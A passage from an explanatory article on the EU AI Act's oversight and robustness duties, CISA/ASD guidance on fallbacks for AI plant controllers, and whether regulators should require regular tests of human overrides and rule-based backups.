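The slowest drill responses matter more than the average. Even 20 drills that all meet the target are weak evidence, since the true share of late responses could still be as high as 14%. Announced drills are weaker evidence still, because they measure how fast operators respond when they expect an alarm.

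### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to SAIG's summary, *Menselijk toezicht artikel 14*, overseers must be able not only to override and stop the system but also to understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bahner's experiment suggests that awareness alone does little to counter this bias, since people who had experienced failures checked more than people who had only heard about them.

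Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act therefore does not require a fallback in every case.

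Other articles of the Act require providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, and require the organisations that use it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles set no interval for practising an override or testing the fallback. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody has tried the stop button for three years, but the Act leaves that to interpretation.

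These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the delay and argues that the amendment also weakens the Act's safeguards on AI literacy, or how well staff understand the systems they use.

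Many cooling controllers may never come under these duties. The listed uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre. An AI controller that only saves energy may not count as a safety component, particularly if independent interlocks and rules keep the plant safe. The owner has less reason to assume the controller is exempt if its failure could endanger people or property.

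### What the guidance on industrial plants asks for

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary, but it covers fallbacks in more detail than the Act does. It recommends that plant owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of AI performance or safety. It also recommends that their safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace the AI, so that staff don't have to work them out during an emergency.

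Owners should settle some of this before they buy a system. The guidance recommends contracts that specify when AI features can be turned off and let the operator control the shutoff. It also recommends asking whether the system can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Otherwise, owners may find that only the vendor can disable the AI controller, or that the fallback rules depend on the same cloud service as the controller and fail at the same time.

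The guidance calls for regular audits and continuous checks of the AI's performance, and says human involvement helps maintain skills for emergencies. But it doesn't tell owners to run the plant on the fallback at set intervals or measure how long an override takes. Like the Act, it mainly requires that an override exist and leaves owners to decide how to keep it working.

### Should regulators require practice?

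The best argument for requiring regular tests is that an untested fallback may protect nobody, even if it satisfies the law. In the earlier example, a fallback that broke once every two years on average would almost certainly be broken after five years without a test. Regular tests would also give regulators a record to inspect. A stop button that works on the day of an inspection does not prove that operators can use it in time.

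Such a requirement would not be unusual. NFPA 110, the American standard for emergency generators, requires them to be run for at least 30 minutes every month, because a generator that nobody runs may not start in a power cut. Rule-based control is also an idle backup, and testing it uses only some extra energy.

One argument against testing an override regularly is that tests can cause accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of backup power that operators ran while the reactor was unstable and some safety systems were disabled. Thapa and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure has to run continuously and offers few opportunities for testing. If each planned switch to the fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage, testing every 14 days adds an expected cost of $2,600 a year. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected cost would be about $260,000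 a year.

If a planned switch to the fallback fails once in 100 attempts, even in calm weather with staff standing by, an emergency switch will probably fail more often. This is a more serious problem than the cost of the tests, and the owner should repair the fallback, or test it in a simulator first, instead of relying on it untested.

A more convincing objection is that one rule can't suit every system. Unannounced takeovers on public roads would put people at risk, and a robot carrying a heavy load may be unable to stop safely. A fixed schedule could also become a formality, where owners always test on a mild morning with their best operator on duty.

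Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring a result instead of a method. At least once a year, and after any major change to the plant, an owner would have to show that operators can switch in the time available and that the fallback then keeps the plant within its limits. The owner of a cooling plant could run it on its rules, and a carmaker could use simulators and test tracks. The case for this requirement is strong for plants whose fallback is rule-based control, because the test is cheap and an untested fallback can fail when operators need it.
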